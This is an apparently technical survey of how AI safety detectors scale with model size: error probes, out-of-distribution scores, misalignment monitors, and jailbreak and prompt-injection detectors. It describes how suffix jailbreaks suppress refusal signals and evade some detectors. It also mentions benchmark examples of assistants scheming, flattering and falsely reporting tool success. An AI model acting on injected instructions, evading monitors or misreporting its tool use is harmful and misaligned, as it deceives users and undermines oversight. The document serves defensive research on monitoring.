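Tests on whole answers also need to control for other easily measured signals. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe for wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.81 on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but a baseline that used only the text already reached 0.78 and 0.77. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also controls for question difficulty. Early in a model's reasoning, activations added little to a baseline that included difficulty when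 answers to different questions were compared, although they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Difficulty matters for size comparisons because the questions that are difficult for a model change with its size.

### How much data the probe gets

A linear probe on one layer has 896 weights for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 8,192 for the largest. With equal training data, the larger probe has fewer examples per weight, which could make the larger model look worse than it is. Carmichael therefore gave most models 350 training tokens per activation.

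A budget of 350 tokens per activation was too small for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. Its partial correlation stayed near 0.15 at every budget from 150 to 450, then rose to 0.215 at 600 and 0.248 at 1,000. Carmichael used the figure at 600. At 350, the signal would have appeared to almost double between this model and the one with 1.5 billion parameters, mostly because the smaller model's probe had too little data.

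Wu and Wei also found that probes need more labelled data on small models. To reach an error of 0.20 on true and false statements, the all-layer probe needed about 480 labelled examples on the 72-billion-parameter model and 310,000 on the smallest. Comparing models using few labels can therefore exaggerate the benefit of size. The gap in error between these two models was 0.12 with a million labels, while Wu and Wei's fitted curve implies a gap of about 0.26 with 1,000.

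The number of labels can affect which probe design works better. With 10,000 labels, the all-layer probe beat the single-token probe on the three largest Qwen2.5 models but not on the four smaller ones. A comparison that uses only one design and one number of labels could therefore favour either the smaller or the larger models.

### Where Carmichael's signal disappears

Carmichael's best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models built to study the effects of training and scale. All sizes use the same training text, tokenizer and type of optimiser. The last column of the table uses a stricter control, which also removes whatever a trained predictor can extract from the model's final layer.

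| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads | Partial correlation | With stricter control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The signal collapses at 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but not at 1 billion. The two models where it collapses both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the parts of each layer that draw on earlier tokens). A second 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a version of the text with duplicates removed, scored 0.100. Reading other layers or using a small neural network as the probe did not restore the signal to the level of the other six models.

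Llama showed a similar break. The partial correlation was 0.286 in the 1-billion-parameter model but only 0.091 and 0.093 in the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5 and GPT-2 showed no such break. The correlation stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and close to 0.29 in all four sizes of GPT-2.

Carmichael then followed two Pythia models of equal width through training. After about half a billion tokens, the signal was strong in both the 1B model (0.315) and the 1.4B model (0.297), so the 1.4B model's 24-layer design can carry it. By step 16,000, the signal had dropped to 0.134 in the 1B model and 0.123 in the 1.4B model. The 1B model recovered to 0.252 by step 32,000, while the 1.4B model ended at 0.106. Over the same period, the 1.4B model became much better at predicting text and finished ahead of the 1B model. Carmichael concludes that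 training erased the signal.

The 1.4B model's score fluctuated more than "erased" suggests. At step 64,000 it was back up to 0.214, slightly above the final score of the 2.8B model, which Carmichael counts as having kept its signal. If training had stopped there, the 1.4B model would have counted as keeping its signal too.

### Does architecture matter more than size?

The Pythia results rule out a simple effect of size on this signal, because the scores neither rise nor fall steadily with parameter count. They are weaker evidence that architecture is the cause. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the results can't show which of the two matters, and learning rate and batch size also change with model size.

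Coincidence is also hard to rule out. Carmichael reports a probability of 1 in 28 that a pair of models picked in advance would be the two lowest scorers of the eight. But the 2.8B and 6.9B models also share their layer and head counts, so the family has two matching pairs, and the chance that one of them would be the two lowest scorers is 2 in 28, or about 7%. The repeat at 1.4B makes it less likely that the low score at that size was an accident of one training run. A better test is possible at 410M, because *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs with different random seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, including 410M.

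Across families, architecture alone does not determine the partial correlation. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, 16 heads and 1,024 activations per layer, the same as Pythia 410M, yet its partial correlation is 0.290. Mistral 7B has the same number of layers and heads and the same width as Llama 3.1 8B, but scores 0.313 against Llama's 0.093. Carmichael attributes this to the training recipe, which he argues changes which architectures collapse. That fits the data, but the comparisons are observational, since Mistral and Meta changed many things at once.

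The signal is also narrow, because an "error" here is a token that the model predicted worse than its confidence implied, not a false claim. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, Carmichael's probes had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57 at picking out confident false answers. The practical gain was small even on ordinary text. Carmichael counted every token with above-median loss as an error, then flagged 20% of tokens with the probe and 20% with the confidence score. On the smallest GPT-2 model, errors that the probe caught and confidence missed made up 14.9% of all errors. Errors caught by random flags and missed by confidence would have made up 13.0%.

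A different choice of training text would also have produced quite a different list of collapsed models. Probes trained on Wikipedia still worked on general web text, though less strongly. But when Carmichael trained probes directly on web text, the partial correlation was slightly negative in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 1B, two of the models that had kept the signal on Wikipedia.

Independent studies with other targets do not find the same pattern. Li and colleagues predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. Their baseline combined the question, the chosen answer, the output probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding activations to this baseline raised AUROC by 0.060 on Llama 3.1 8B, which Carmichael counts as collapsed, and by only 0.029 on Qwen2.5 7B. Goel and colleagues' probes detected planted arithmetic mistakes with an AUROC above 0.98 on both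 of the Llama models that Carmichael counts as collapsed. The same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong, on both the Llama and the Qwen models.

The pattern across Pythia model sizes also differs when the probe has another target. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed the models for an association stated in the prompt. The 160M and 410M models were near chance, and all those with at least a billion parameters did about equally well. In Carmichael's test, the 160M model had the strongest signal. The prompt study used one fixed middle layer, which may have hurt the small models, but layer choice would not explain why the 1.4B model collapses in Carmichael's test and does well in the prompt study.

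None of these studies repeats Carmichael's measurement, so they don't refute it, but they do suggest that a collapse in one signal is poor evidence about others. A team moving to a new model should treat architecture and training recipe as possible causes of a sudden change in its detector, and should not assume that a smooth trend with model size will continue when either changes.

### A protocol for comparing sizes

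1. Decide whether the subject model or the detector is growing, and hold the other fixed. If a probe gains weights because the subject model is wider or deeper, include some pairs of models with equal depth.
2. Use one family and one release, with at least four sizes that span a factor of ten. Keep base and instruction-tuned models apart. Plot results against parameters, and list training compute and benchmark scores for each model.
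3. Repeat the comparison in a second family and fit it separately. Pooling the two would mix size with training recipe.
4. Give every model the same test inputs. If the models write their own answers, use the same questions and report each model's error rate and how difficult it finds them.
5. Try the same set of relative depths on every model, so that each gets the same number of chances. Choose the layer on validation data and test it on fresh cases.
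6. Train each probe at several data budgets, up to the point where more data stops helping even the smallest model. Compare the models there, and again at the budget the team can afford.
7. For errors, report what the probe adds to a baseline that includes top probability, entropy, answer length and question difficulty. Fix that list before looking at the results.
8. If one size falls off the trend, look at neighbouring checkpoints, other training runs and a second dataset before blaming its architecture.

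## Inputs unlike the training data

A probe for harmful requests learns from examples, which don't exist for attacks that no one has thought of yet. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to avoid this problem by learning only what normal inputs look like and flagging whatever looks different.

Larger models are mostly better at detecting inputs unlike their training data, but in several studies they were worse, and in at least one of those the cause was a flaw in the detection score.

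### Four ways to score an unusual input

**Maximum softmax probability** needs a classifier, such as one that sorts bank customers' messages by topic. The softmax function turns the classifier's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one, and the OOD score is one minus the largest of them. If the largest probability is 0.95, for "transfer money", the message scores 0.05. If the largest is only 0.40, the message scores 0.60. The method can fail because a classifier may give one topic a high probability even when the message fits none of its topics.

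**Likelihood** is the probability that a generative model trained on normal data gives to the whole input. For text, researchers usually convert it to perplexity, which corrects for length. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity.

**Cosine distance** is one minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The detector uses it to compare a new input with normal examples.

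**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an input's activations are from the average of the normal ones, relative to how much normal activations vary in that direction:

d(x) = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the activation vector for input x, and μ_c is the average vector for class c. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair of activations varies together. All classes share one Σ, and if there are no class labels, one overall average replaces the μ_c. (Strictly, this is the squared distance, but most detectors use it as it stands.)

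Suppose a model has two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. For an input with activations (a, b), the formula becomes (a² + b² − 1.8ab)/0.19. An input at (1, 1) scores 0.2/0.19, or about 1, while an input at (1, −1) scores 3.8/0.19, or 20. Both are the same straight-line distance from the centre, but (1, −1) scores higher because it breaks the usual pattern.

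### From image models to BERT

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that generative models can assign higher likelihood to images unlike their training data than to new images like it, though many researchers had expected likelihood to be a dependable score. They trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow needed 3.46 bits per dimension to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A detector that flagged unlikely images would therefore have flagged the CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers. The same thing happened when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and also with two other types of generative model. Stopping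 training early would not have helped, because the gap was present throughout training.

For a simplified version of Glow, the gap can be traced to the averages and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model. A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions shows how this can happen. It is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away. A bland input near the centre would therefore have a higher likelihood than any typical sample, despite resembling none of them.

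Scores that use a pretrained model's activations or class probabilities have a better record. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues found in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) that models such as BERT, an early language model, detected unfamiliar text better than older designs, many of which did worse than chance. They also found that larger models were "not necessarily more robust", but robustness here mainly means staying accurate on unfamiliar data, which a model can do without detecting that the data is unfamiliar.

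*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reported that large pretrained transformers detected unfamiliar inputs much better than the best earlier methods. AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.96 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from those of the similar CIFAR-100, and from 0.66 to 0.77 on a genomics test. These gains can't be attributed to size alone, because pretraining and architecture also changed.

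In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) came closer to a real size comparison. They fine-tuned several sizes of BERT and its successor RoBERTa to sort requests to a digital assistant, then tested whether the models could detect requests of other kinds. Larger models did clearly better on CLINC150, a dataset with 150 types of request. They did only slightly better on another dataset, ROSTD, perhaps because RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance already had an AUROC of 0.998 there. Even on CLINC150, size was not the only factor. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, did not harm detection with Mahalanobis distance but made detection with maximum softmax probability worse.

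Their analysis also suggests that Mahalanobis distance works because, after fine-tuning, normal requests occupy only a few directions in activation space, roughly as many as there are request types. Unusual requests deviate along the remaining directions, where normal ones hardly vary. Mahalanobis distance divides by that small variance, so even a small deviation produces a large score. The detector still failed when an unusual request was close in meaning to a normal one. It classified "read my friend's text message" as normal because sending a text was one of the known request types.

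### LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion parameters

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested four sizes of LLaMA without fine-tuning. They compared cosine distance, Mahalanobis distance, maximum softmax probability and the energy score, which combines the raw outputs for all classes instead of taking the top probability.

Their tests included far and near shifts. In a far shift, the unusual inputs come from a different kind of dataset, such as trivia questions when the normal inputs are sentences from film reviews. In a near shift, they come from the same domain. The researchers created near shifts by treating half of the banking request types in CLINC150 as normal and the rest as unusual, and did the same with travel requests.

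On far shifts, both distance scores had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size, so there was no meaningful trend. Scores based on output probabilities did much worse and did not reliably improve with model size. With film reviews as the normal data, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 0.905 on the 7B model to 0.776 on the 65B. Without fine-tuning, LLaMA often fails to name any of the classes, so the probabilities it gives to their names mean little.

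The near shifts are more informative. The table gives AUROC.

| LLaMA model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| 13B | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.922 |
| 30B | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| 65B | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.976 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that near-shift detection improves with scale, and the 65B model has the best result in every column. But more than half of the gain in each column comes from the step from 30B to 65B, so the trend depends heavily on one model, and Mahalanobis distance got slightly worse between 13B and 30B on both tests. The improvement looks much bigger at a fixed threshold. When the threshold flagged 5% of normal travel requests, cosine distance missed 74% of the unusual ones on the 7B model and 8% on the 65B model.

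Fine-tuning helped as much as size did. After training on the normal requests, the 7B model beat the untuned 65B model in all four columns, with AUROCs between 0.958 and 0.980. Storing the 7B model's weights at lower precision (8 bits), a common way to save memory, cut the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on film reviews from 0.991 to 0.955. A team that compresses only its largest model could easily mistake this drop for an effect of size.

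Overall, the researchers favoured cosine distance, which has the advantage of needing very little data. When they fine-tuned the 7B model on one example per class, cosine distance had an AUROC of at least 0.905 on every dataset. Mahalanobis distance was at chance, because one example per class is too few to estimate a covariance matrix.

They attribute the success of cosine distance to the spread of LLaMA's activation vectors. In RoBERTa, sentence vectors point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between CLINC150 sentences, so the angles between them barely distinguish one sentence from another. In LLaMA 7B the average is 0.47. This spread may well be why cosine distance works on LLaMA at all, but it doesn't explain why cosine distance outperforms Mahalanobis distance on the larger models. They measured the spread only at 7B, where Mahalanobis distance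 was slightly better on both near shifts. RoBERTa's similar vector directions did not always hurt detection either, since its cosine score reached 0.998 with newsgroup posts as the normal data.

Another possible reason is the size of the covariance matrix. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and the 65B model has 8,192. The matrix therefore grows from about 8 million distinct entries to 34 million, while the number of examples used to estimate them stays the same.

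### Normalising changes which models look good

Mahalanobis distance also assumes that activations follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every class. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, checked this assumption on image classifiers, after noticing that the score worked very unevenly. One model, SwinV2-B, classified 87.1% of ordinary test images correctly but missed 58.2% of unfamiliar ones. An older vision transformer with a lower accuracy, 84.5%, missed only 31.3%. (All figures for missed images in this study allow false alarms on 5% of familiar images.)

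The cause was the norm, or length, of the activation vectors. In SwinV2-B, norms varied far more within and between classes than the assumption allows, and inputs with short vectors got low scores whether or not they resembled the training data. Plain images, such as a solid black square, tend to produce short vectors, so the detector could accept them as normal. SwinV2-B failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images.

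The fix is to divide every vector by its norm first, which leaves only its direction. With this change, SwinV2-B passed all 17 tests and missed 31.3% of the unfamiliar photographs, down from 58.2%. Of the 44 models in the study, 41 improved, and the average share of unfamiliar images missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%.

Normalising also changed the apparent effect of model size. The table shows the percentage missed, averaged over five datasets, for four model families, all pretrained on the same large image collection.

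| Family, smallest to largest | Standard score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 (T, B, L) | 32.5, 25.0, 27.8 | 28.6, 21.0, 18.8 |
| SwinV2 (B, L) | 41.6, 41.8 | 26.7, 24.7 |
| DeiT3 (S, B, L) | 50.2, 39.8, 34.9 | 42.4, 32.5, 30.1 |
| ViT-augreg (T, S, B, L) | 55.5, 36.7, 25.7, 21.0 | 48.0, 31.7, 28.3, 23.9 |

The largest ConvNeXtV2 looks worse than the middle one with the standard score, but is the best model in the table with the normalised score. The two largest ViT-augreg models got slightly worse with normalisation, because their norms already behaved roughly as the formula assumes and normalising discarded useful information. A team that sees detection get worse on a larger model should therefore try the normalised score before attributing the drop to the model.

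Something similar could be happening in LLaMA. Cosine distance ignores vector length too, so uneven norms in the larger models would also explain why it does best there. This is a guess, but anyone with the models could easily check it.

### Unforeseen failures in language models

The studies so far tested whether models could detect a change of topic or dataset. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests the detection of unfamiliar misbehaviour, which is closer to what a safety team wants. Its benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has seven sets of conversations in which an assistant misbehaves in ways deliberately excluded from the detector's training data. The sets include examples of jailbreaks, extreme flattery, scheming, insecure code and lying about the use of software tools.

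The baseline is a guard model, an LLM fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The researchers added a perplexity score, a Mahalanobis score computed on the guard model's activations, or both. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe conversations caught when 1% of familiar safe ones raise a false alarm.

| Model | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
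|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 35.4 | 38.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0 | 41.4 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5 | 34.6 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4 | 40.6 | 43.0 | 40.8 |

These averages include one set of familiar unsafe conversations. Without it, the guard based on Gemma 2 9B catches 31.3% instead of 38.8%, though the trends stay the same.

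In Qwen2.5, every method improves with size, and the smallest model with both OOD scores slightly beats a guard model 20 times larger without them. Feng and colleagues expect the trend to continue in larger models. Gemma 2 gives reason to doubt this, because all three combinations did worse at 27B than at 9B. The researchers suspect that their training settings, which they kept the same at every size, were unsuitable for the 27B model.

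But the 27B guard model outperformed the 9B one on its own, so the rule for combining the scores may be the cause instead. The rule gave the OOD score the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. Adding perplexity changed the result by up to 15 percentage points at 9B but by less than two on every test set at 27B, which suggests that the rule gave perplexity almost no weight at 27B.

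The averages also hide failures whose detection hardly improved. For Qwen2.5 with the Mahalanobis score, detection of jailbreaks doubled from 27% to 54% between the smallest and largest models. Detection of scheming fell from 42% to 33%, then rose to 43%. Detection of insecure code and the two kinds of lying about tools stayed below 4% at every size.

MOOD scales the detector and not the subject model, so it can't show whether larger models' own failures are easier or harder to notice.

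Researchers train "quirky" models to behave differently when a cue, such as a person's name, appears in the prompt, and then look for unusual activations inside the model when the quirk is active. In a post titled *mad research update*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.95 in early results. But a detector could have got a perfect score just from whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob". When the group varied the names, detection became harder on some datasets.

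According to EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, the same approach did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B, a model of similar size. Llama's quirks were weaker on the difficult datasets but still obvious in its behaviour. Two methods that modelled normal activations in more elaborate ways did about as well as Mahalanobis distance. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many combinations of features and scores and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

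### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the detector's training data. The guard model based on Gemma 2 9B flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis score added, it flagged 98.4%. The conversations were unlike the training data, so the score was correct, but a company that blocked everything flagged would have blocked nearly all harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the normal data cut false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the share of unsafe conversations caught. This fix needs little data, but the team has to know which harmless group it has left out.

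Unsafe conversations can also look ordinary. When an assistant claims that a failed tool call succeeded, most of the words are the same as in an honest report. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it mostly misses the difference. It helped more with flattery, which has surprising words throughout. Mahalanobis distance can also miss unsafe conversations, because the guard model's activations may not preserve a distinction that made no difference in its training. The same objection applies to jailbreak detectors that use these distances, and to OOD scores as a test for wrong answers, since a model can be wrong about a familiar question.

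Some researchers add to the confusion by using "anomaly" for failures, even common ones. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of AI agents, counts failed actions as anomalies. Depending on the setup, 8% to 30% of these occurred in tasks that the agents still solved. Stronger models did not always have fewer anomalies, so upgrading to one may not lower the base rate.

A larger model might not solve the Swahili problem and could make it worse. If its activations separate languages and topics more cleanly, harmless unfamiliar inputs will stand out more, and so will dangerous ones. The Swahili test covered only one model size, so it doesn't show how scale affects the problem.

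## Jailbreaks and other adversarial prompts

Unfamiliar prompts are often harmless, and attackers try to make harmful prompts look familiar. A jailbreak disguises a request that developers trained the model to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in content, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for a user. The instruction may be harmless in itself, such as to delete a calendar entry, but the user never asked for it.

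As models get larger, three things can change in different directions: how often attacks succeed, how clearly they show up in the model's activations, and how many of them a detector flags. There is little evidence on the effect of size, because the 2026 studies of jailbreak detectors mostly test one size per model family. The best comparisons of detection across model sizes are for prompt injection.

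### What gives an attack away

Some jailbreaks append a string of tokens found by automated search, which usually reads as gibberish. A perplexity filter can catch these. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one that scores short stretches of text against twelve types of jailbreak on four models. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught every instance of one such suffix attack on three models and a quarter on the fourth. Averaged over all twelve types, it caught only 9% to 17%, because most jailbreaks are fluent.

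Other detectors measure the model's recognition of harm or its tendency to refuse, which are separate signals. *HARC* (2026) finds that the directions for harm and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in the late layers, and suggests that some jailbreaks succeed by suppressing refusal, whether or not the harm signal is present. If so, a detector that relies on refusal will miss those jailbreaks. This may be why HiddenDetect, which scores how closely activations point along a refusal direction, failed on the suffix attack on Llama-3 in tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.090, meaning that ordinary prompts scored higher than attacks 91% of the time.

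The harm signal may also disappear. Under the same attack, a linear probe trained on openly harmful requests had an AUROC of only 0.586 on Llama-3, though it reached 0.88 to 0.97 on the other three models.

For prompt injection, the useful distinction is between instructions and data. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models the same command either to carry out or to summarise, and tested whether probes could tell the two uses apart. They reversed how quotation marks matched the two uses between training and testing, so that the probes couldn't rely on them. The probes still had AUROCs of 0.924 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B, while a baseline that used only length, position, punctuation and format scored 0.508.

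A detector can also follow a prompt's path through a model's layers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTK, which keeps a bank of known harmless and harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, MTK finds the harmless examples closest to the new prompt and counts how many harmful ones are closer. The counts from successive layers form the path, and an outlier detector trained on the paths of harmless prompts flags unusual ones. The idea is that a jailbreak starts near the harmful examples and drifts towards the harmless ones.

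Zhang and colleagues report that MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama-2 7B, with a 5% false positive rate on ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. But Tehabsim and colleagues found that on three of their four models, suffix-attack prompts had fewer harmful neighbours than ordinary prompts. MTK therefore responds to unusual paths, whether or not they run near harmful examples, and has the same weaknesses as other out-of-distribution methods.

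Such signals also vary with the model family and the task. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects jailbreaks from trends in entropy at intermediate layers. A downward trend indicates a jailbreak in Llama and Qwen3, but an upward trend does in Gemma, so a rule developed on Llama or Qwen3 would flag the wrong prompts in Gemma, and vice versa. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) looks for unusual sequences in the model's provisional predictions after each layer. This method detected injections with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on five simple classification tasks, but worked poorly on questions that test knowledge.

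In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found distinct internal patterns for jailbreaks in several model families, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. When they skipped the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal in a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, they blocked 78% of jailbreaks and left behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters, and they compared stages of training rather than model sizes.

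### Whether the attack succeeds

The studies with the longest series of model sizes measure attack success. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned most of the models as classifiers, for tasks such as recognising spam. An attack succeeded if 10 to 25 added tokens changed a correct answer to a wrong one. They left out examples that the model got wrong before the attack, so that a larger model's higher accuracy would not count as robustness.

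Without safety training, larger models resisted attacks better on only some tasks. In judging film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. In detecting spam, attacks succeeded more often on the 6.7-billion-parameter model than on one with 124 million. In comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Size helped consistently only in a test of harmful questions on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, where each model resisted attacks better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat versions' safety training, since larger models learn more from each adversarial example.

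They tested that explanation with adversarial training, repeatedly attacking a model and training it on the results. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. At every model size, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continued, attacking large models would eventually take more computation than defending them, but no model in the study had reached that point.

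Adversarial training on attack strings at the end of a prompt gave larger models most of the same protection when the string came slightly earlier, but it did not reliably protect any model against strings at the start.

These results also apply to detectors, because many guard models are fine-tuned classifiers like the ones Howe and colleagues attacked. A larger guard model may be more accurate on known attacks without being harder to fool. Adding a perplexity filter may not help much, since one of the three attack methods got past one in a spot check.

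### Whether the model recognises it

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, cover the widest range of model sizes. They probed eight models, from Qwen3.5 2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3. The models worked as agents on tasks involving emails, files and other tools, and each probe predicted whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction, regardless of whether the model obeyed it. The attacks, tasks and agent instructions in the test were all absent from the probe's training data.

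AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 and showed no sign of rising with model size. The 2-billion-parameter model scored highest, and Kimi-K3 scored 0.977. Dong and colleagues chose each model's best layer on the test data, which normally favours larger models, so the comparison is unlikely to have hidden an advantage of size. The depth of the best layer varied a lot even within Qwen3.5, from 6% of the way through the 9B model to 28% through the 27B and 29% through the 2B.

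The trend may be flat because the evidence is largely in the text. A probe on Qwen3 8B did about as well on transcripts written by the other models as each model's own probe did. A team could therefore use a small open model to check a larger model's inputs, even without access to the larger model's activations.

The earlier *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) allows a cleaner comparison of two model sizes within a family. Its method, TaskTracker, records the last token's activations after the model has read only the user's request, and again after it has also read a retrieved document. A linear probe then classifies the difference between the two. A document that contains only information should barely change the model's representation of its task, whereas an injected instruction should shift it.

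The six models tested have 3.8 to 70 billion parameters and include two sizes each of Phi-3 and Llama-3. At the best layer tested, AUROC was 0.998 for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 and 0.996 for the 14-billion one. The two Llama-3 models tied at 0.994, but how they compare depends on the depth of the layer. Ranges in the table give the results from the nearest layers tested on either side of a given depth.

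| Depth in Llama-3 | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.955 | 0.990–0.994 |
| Half | 0.989 | 0.968 |
| Three quarters | 0.994 | 0.937–0.963 |
| Last layer | 0.972 | 0.933 |

Injections are easier to detect in the larger model a quarter of the way through its layers, but harder at every later point, because the signal peaks earlier in that model. Someone who compared only the last layers would conclude that injections become harder to detect as models grow.

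The scores are also too close to 1.0 to reveal a modest effect of model size. On a harder private dataset with long documents, several languages and subtler injections, the score of the probe for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 fell from 0.996 to 0.934, then recovered to 0.989 after retraining on similar data. Abdelnabi and colleagues report this test for only one model size, although a test this hard would be much better for detecting any trend across sizes.

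### Recognising an attack and following it anyway

A model may follow a prompt injection even if it can recognise one. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) had fifteen models carry out tasks on web pages that contained injections, and separately asked the same models whether the pages contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page when asked.

Yu and colleagues similarly found that probes could read the role of the text at earlier layers than those where changing it had much effect. When a model was about to choose one tool, they replaced the part of its activations along the instruction–data direction with the same part from a run that called for a different tool. In Qwen2.5 7B, this never changed the choice at layers 8 to 16, but changed it 82% to 98% of the time at layers 18 to 22.

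Dong and colleagues tried to get models to act on the injections they recognise. When a probe detected an injection, they inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult tasks, this cut attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3 8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5 27B. They also found the same signal in two base models, before any safety training, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. Models seem to learn to recognise injections during pretraining, but later training often fails to make them act on that recognition.

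Differences in how often attacks succeed complicate comparisons of detectors across model sizes. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compared five internal detectors on two mixture-of-experts models with 26 and 35 billion parameters. Detectors trained to recognise injections were generally better at detecting failed attacks, while those based on where the model directs its attention, or on whether it confuses data with instructions, were better at detecting successful ones. If a larger model resists more attacks, the first group could therefore score higher on it and the second group lower, even if their ability to detect each type of attack is unchanged. Studies should report results for successful and failed attacks separately at every model size.

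### What a table of different models can show

The table gives the average AUROC over twelve types of jailbreak in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. GradSafe compares the changes that training on the prompt would make to the model's weights with the changes that training on known unsafe prompts would make.

| Detector | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 0.962 | 0.943 | 0.912 |
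| GradSafe | 0.937 | 0.947 | 0.786 | 0.806 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 0.591 | 0.626 | 0.930 |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 0.938 | 0.881 | 0.889 |
| Perplexity | 0.574 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.521 |

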